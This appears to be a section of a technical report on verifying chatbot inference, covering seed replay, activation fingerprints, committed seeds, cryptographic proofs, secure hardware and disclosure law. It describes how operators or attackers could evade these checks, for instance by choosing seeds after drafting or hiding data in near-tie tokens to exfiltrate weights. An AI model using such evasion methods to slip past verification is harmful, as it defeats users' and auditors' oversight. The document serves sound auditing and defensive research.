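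Counts of input tokens are even less informative about selection, because every draft starts from the same prompt. They can reveal differences in how a service prepares a prompt, but *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found them unreliable for identifying a model's family. A rule that worked perfectly on its development data could assess only half of the new cases, and it detected only half of the matches among those. The paper recommends fixing all thresholds before testing new data, which would be just as important when auditing for suspicious delays or bills.

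## Checking how an answer was produced

An auditor can also check a single answer by replaying the random draws that produced it, because the same model, input, settings and seed should give the same draft. Replay can expose selection on any criterion, but only if the operator could not choose the seed.

### Replaying an answer from its seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a replay method called Token-DiFR. It relies on a common way of drawing tokens. The software uses the seed to generate a random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies each number by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "Yes" scores 1 and "No" scores 0 at temperature 1, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3 and 1.8. The totals are 1.3 and 1.8, so the model writes "No". Over many seeds, the model writes "Yes" 73% of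 the time.

The auditor runs the prompt and the served answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the token scores at every position. The auditor then adds the random numbers from the seed to these scores, and the token with the highest total at each position is the one the service should have chosen. The test measures the gap between that total and the served token's total. The gap is zero if the service chose the correct token, and would be 0.5 if it had written "Yes" in the example. The auditor caps very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens. Processing a finished answer this way is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

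With the right seed, over 98% of tokens usually match. The share ranged from 95% to almost 100% across the study's honest setups, which used different chips and software. With the wrong seed, 76–85% still matched, because the model gives many tokens such high probability that the random numbers make no difference. The gaps at the remaining tokens quickly reveal the wrong seed. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B. Its last column is the chance that a wrong-seed sample has a larger average gap than an honest one.

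| Tokens checked | Chance of ranking the wrong seed as worse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 30 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.99% |
| 300 | over 99.99% |

The researchers drew these tokens at random from many answers. A single 100-token answer could give less evidence, especially if it contains a long quotation or list, where the model has little choice of words.

Honest tokens sometimes fail to match because of hardware noise. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a token's score. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. This noise makes small changes hard to detect. When the researchers pooled results from different chips, they could not reliably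 use the average gap to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B, even with 10,000 tokens. Wrong seeds remained easy to detect.

The auditor also needs to know exactly how the service draws tokens. Many services speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens for the main model to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this setup, and their proposed extension would require the service to record how it chose each token.

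### Why activation fingerprints cannot expose selection

Some checks use the model's internal activations instead of its random draws. In Activation-DiFR, a second method from the same paper, the service sends a compressed summary of the activations at each token. The auditor runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the summaries. This can reveal a model with 4-bit weights from two tokens and requires no seed.

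However, matching fingerprints show only that the model produces those activations when it reads the text. An operator could write an answer by hand, run it through the model and send fingerprints that match. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call this proof of "reconstructability" and distinguish it from proof that the model generated the text. With best-of-4, all four drafts would pass, so a match doesn't explain why the user received one draft rather than another.

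### Fixing the seed before any draft exists

Replay has the same weakness if the operator reports the seed afterwards. An operator could generate drafts from seeds 1 to 4, serve the third and report seed 3. The answer would replay correctly, as would each of the three discarded drafts.

The seed must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the user's software or a public source of random numbers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, require that nobody who controls the server can choose the seed or keep restarting until they get one that suits them. They also want a limit on retries that others can audit.

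The order of events matters too. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, study a system in which a server commits to a record of its computation and a random draw then decides which parts it must prove. If the draw depends only on the server's own record, a dishonest server can keep changing the record until the draw misses the false parts. With the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Their solution is to accept one record per request and only then reveal a random number from outside. A similar procedure for chatbot answers could work as follows:

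1. The user's software sends the question and a hash of a random number. The hash commits the software to the number without revealing it.
2. The operator returns a hash of the complete input, including the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the sampling settings.
3. The user's software reveals the random number, which becomes the seed.
4. The operator generates the answer and sends it.

The second step prevents the operator from getting new drafts by making trivial changes to the input, such as altering a timestamp in the system prompt. A random number published after that step could replace the user's number, provided the operator cannot choose which published number to use. Lim and Yong also warn that a retry or a new session number must not give the server another chance at the same request.

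The procedure has to cover ordinary users, because if only auditors supplied seeds, the operator could recognise the auditors and select answers for everyone else. Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar concern about audits at temperature zero, which need no seed but leave a provider free to cheat at other temperatures.

With a fixed seed, an operator can change the stance rate only by replacing the prescribed draft. Raising support for a tax from 20% to 59% requires replacing at least 39% of answers. An ordinary retry loop would replace more, but an operator could keep to that minimum by serving the prescribed draft whenever all the alternatives were also unfavourable. The table shows how many answers an auditor would have to replay for a 99% chance of finding at least one replacement, assuming that replay detects every replacement and gives no false positives. The last column shows the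 average number of answers needed for the likelihood-ratio test with a known reference rate.

| Selection | Answers replaced, at minimum | Answers to replay | Answers for the statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 59% | 39% | 10 | 13 |
| 50% to 55% | 5% | 90 | 920 |
| 20% to 59%, on a random tenth of requests | 3.9% | 116 | 1,010 |
| 50% to 55%, on a random tenth of requests | 0.5% | 919 | 92,000 |

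Replay has the greatest advantage over the statistical test when selection is slight or rare. Halving the shift roughly doubles the number of answers that must be replayed but quadruples the number needed for the test.

### Selection within the noise

An auditor has to tolerate some mismatches, and an operator could select among the answers that fall within that tolerance. Rinberg and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which an attacker controls a company's servers and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding data in its answers. They proved that an answer can carry no more bits of hidden information than the base-2 logarithm of the number of texts the checker would accept. For Qwen3-30B, their method limited the hidden information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what was possible without checks, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. If a model occupied one terabyte and the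 service sent out about that much text a day, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

That is good protection against theft, but changing a stance requires much less information. In their experiments, noise left the choice of token open at about 2% of positions. A 400-token answer would have about eight such positions. With two acceptable tokens at each, the operator could choose among up to 2⁸ = 256 texts. These would be far less varied than 256 independent drafts, because many near-ties are between words with similar meanings, and a change late in an answer rarely alters its stance. Nobody appears to have measured how far an operator could shift a stance this way.

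*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a test for this kind of deviation. On honest servers, only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens mismatched, but 41–87% of answers contained a mismatch, so an auditor cannot treat every such answer as suspicious. The test also considers how close the two leading tokens were, because noise can easily reverse a narrow lead but should rarely reverse a wide one.

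The researchers use 250 honest answers to set seven thresholds for the lead and estimate how often an honest answer has a mismatch above each one. They then bet imaginary money on each new answer, as in the earlier tests, and raise an alarm when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. As long as the prompts and the serving system stay comparable, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, including the chance that the estimated honest rates were wrong.

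Attackers who did not know the seed caused mismatches at clear winners, and the test caught them after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict their changes to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught one such attacker after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B, another hid 0.03 bits per token, or about 12 two-way choices in a 400-token answer, and the test never caught it, even after 250 answers.

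An operator who served another draft would be easy to catch, because that draft would follow different random numbers throughout. But an operator who runs the sampler knows the seed and could instead select among near-ties. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest keeping the random numbers in an isolated sampler, or revealing them only after the server has committed to its choice. The calibration answers must also come from a trusted source, because any selection among near-ties during calibration would become part of the baseline.

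### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check that a particular computation produced a particular output without repeating the computation. Zero-knowledge proofs can also keep the weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the proving time in published systems at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 400-token answer takes between eight seconds and six minutes to prove. Where published comparisons exist, proving takes ten to a thousand times as long as ordinary generation.

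The time needed to produce these proofs has been falling quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it uses a faster chip. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it takes roughly 6 to 10 seconds per 400 tokens. However, it does not yet hide the model's weights.

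Weaker checks take less computation. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the model's activations, then reveals only a small part of it. Lim and Yong prove the computation for only a random sample of a model's layers. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they proved 5 of 163 parts in 21 minutes, and the auditor checked the result in 46 seconds. One such audit would miss a single false part about 98% of the time, so a 95% chance of catching it would take 160 audits. Their system covers only temperature zero, where there are almost no alternative answers to select from.

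*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial services and is closer to what ordinary chatbots would need. It commits the operator to a sampling rule whose random numbers come from a key. As with a seed, the operator must not be able to choose the key after seeing the drafts, because every discarded draft could have an equally valid proof.

No proof can show that an operator never generated extra drafts on another machine, but this doesn't matter if the rules allow only one draft for each request, because any others are useless to the operator. When an operator openly uses best-of-4, the proof has to cover all four drafts, the scorer's rating of each one and the final choice. If the scorer is as large as the model, this could take about eight times as long as proving one answer. The operator could reduce the total proving time by proving only a random sample of answers after serving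 them, provided it cannot predict which ones will be sampled.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and sign a statement identifying the code they are running. This adds much less work than a cryptographic proof, because the chip runs the program as usual and only has to protect and identify it. Camargo proposes a signed statement that covers the weights, the sampling settings, the serving code, any policy that alters answers, and the time. A tamper-evident log would record every change to that policy.

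The statement would have to cover the selection layer too. Otherwise, the protected program could validly sign four drafts and ordinary software outside it could delete three of them. The protected program should therefore choose the answer itself, encrypt it for the user and release only one answer per request. It must also stop the operator from resubmitting the same request under a new number. A seed from the user would help prevent this.

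Secure hardware requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have sometimes extracted secrets by measuring a chip's timing or other side effects. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) mention both problems and propose checking answers by rerunning them on other people's machines, which reportedly takes 1% of the computation needed to generate them. But their method compares activations, so on its own it cannot rule out selection.

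The table compares the four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows about a served answer | What else it needs to rule out hidden selection |
|---|---|---|
| Activation fingerprints | The text and activations are consistent with the model | Proof that the request called for this draft |
| Replay from a seed | The model writes this text from this seed | A seed the operator could not choose, and the full input |
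| Cryptographic proof | A stated computation produced this text | A fixed seed, or coverage of every draft and the choice between them |
| Secure hardware | Identified code ran on the chip | The selection layer inside the protected program, with one answer per request |

### Who could check a closed model

Replay requires a copy of the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on models such as GPT-6 or Claude. The developer can use it to check a reseller's answers or to find out whether someone has tampered with its own servers. Rinberg and colleagues had server tampering in mind, and assume that the model's owner is honest. If the owner is the suspected operator, someone else must control the verifier.

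A regulator or an independent auditing firm could run the verifier in a secure facility, possibly inside the developer's data centre. The auditor would submit records and receive only a score for each answer, without seeing the weights. Rinberg and colleagues recommend restricting how much data can leave the verifier, so that it does not become another way to steal the model. They also suggest running several verifiers isolated from each other, each with its own team. A zero-knowledge proof could also check answers without giving anyone else the weights, but it would take much more computation.

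In either case, the auditor needs to know that the weights it checks are the ones users get. The developer could publish a hash of the weights and include the same hash in its record of each answer. An inspector would also need these records for every request:

- the complete input, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents
- the sampling settings, the seed and evidence of where the seed came from
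- the text of every draft, including the discarded ones
- the version of the scorer, its score for each draft and the selection rule
- the answer the user received and when it was sent

An inspector who has the discarded drafts can measure selection directly. Suppose the records for 1,000 questions about a tax contain 4,000 drafts, and that 20% of the drafts and 59% of the 1,000 served answers support the tax. The inspector can calculate p and q from these figures without a reference model, and can also detect a biased scorer that the operator presents as a measure of quality.

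The discarded drafts take little space. At about 2 kilobytes per draft, four drafts for each of a million answers come to 8 gigabytes. Keeping only their random seeds would save space but make inspection harder, because inspectors would have to regenerate the drafts, and a single mismatch from hardware noise can change all the text that follows it.

An operator could falsify the records by leaving out drafts. Rinberg and colleagues propose a log that covers everything the server sends and that nobody can alter without detection. The operator could also give each user a short receipt, so that an inspector could check volunteers' answers against the log. But if the operator generated four drafts and recorded one, the log would not show the other three, and an inspector could detect them only if the seed had been fixed in advance.

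### Legitimate reasons for reranking and secrecy

Operators can have good reasons to choose among drafts, such as improving safety or quality, or keeping a model's opinions out of its advice. Requiring operators to record their drafts and declare how they choose would still allow these uses, unlike a limit of one draft per request.

Operators also have reasons to keep the details private. Someone who knows exactly how a safety scorer works can write prompts to get harmful drafts past it. Competitors could copy a good scorer or train their own models on discarded drafts. Some drafts are unsafe to publish. The records also contain users' private conversations, so keeping these records for inspectors creates a privacy risk.

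These arguments against publishing everything don't apply to inspection. Camargo suggests that operators publish hashes of their policies and show the contents only to authorised auditors, who could confirm that a policy had not changed since its evaluation. The public could still learn that a selection layer exists, how many drafts it generates and what it is supposed to reward. Auditors would have to judge whether the policy is fair, because hashes and signed statements show only which policy was in use.

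### Whether disclosure laws reach selection layers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Hidden selection could count as deceptive, but proving harm would be harder, since each answer may be defensible and the average effect on opinions is probably small. Camargo points out that tiny effects can add up across many users, but does not claim that undisclosed steering automatically breaks the law. Article 5 also does not require operators to disclose selection that falls short of the ban.

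The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty of disclosure. It requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which decide what information users see first. A selection layer also ranks content, but it ranks drafts written by the operator's own model, and a chatbot may not count as an online platform. Camargo therefore treats the Act as a template for future rules and does not argue that it already covers every such system. If a company pays an operator to favour its product, advertising rules are more relevant. US Federal Trade Commission guidance calls for disclosure of commercial relationships that could affect how consumers understand a recommendation.

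The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, from July 2025, addresses political slant more directly. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because the order refers to outputs, it could plausibly cover a selection layer that favours one side. But it also calls for guidance that lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation. A system prompt would reveal nothing about selection, so an agency would have to ask specifically how many drafts the system generates and how it chooses among them.
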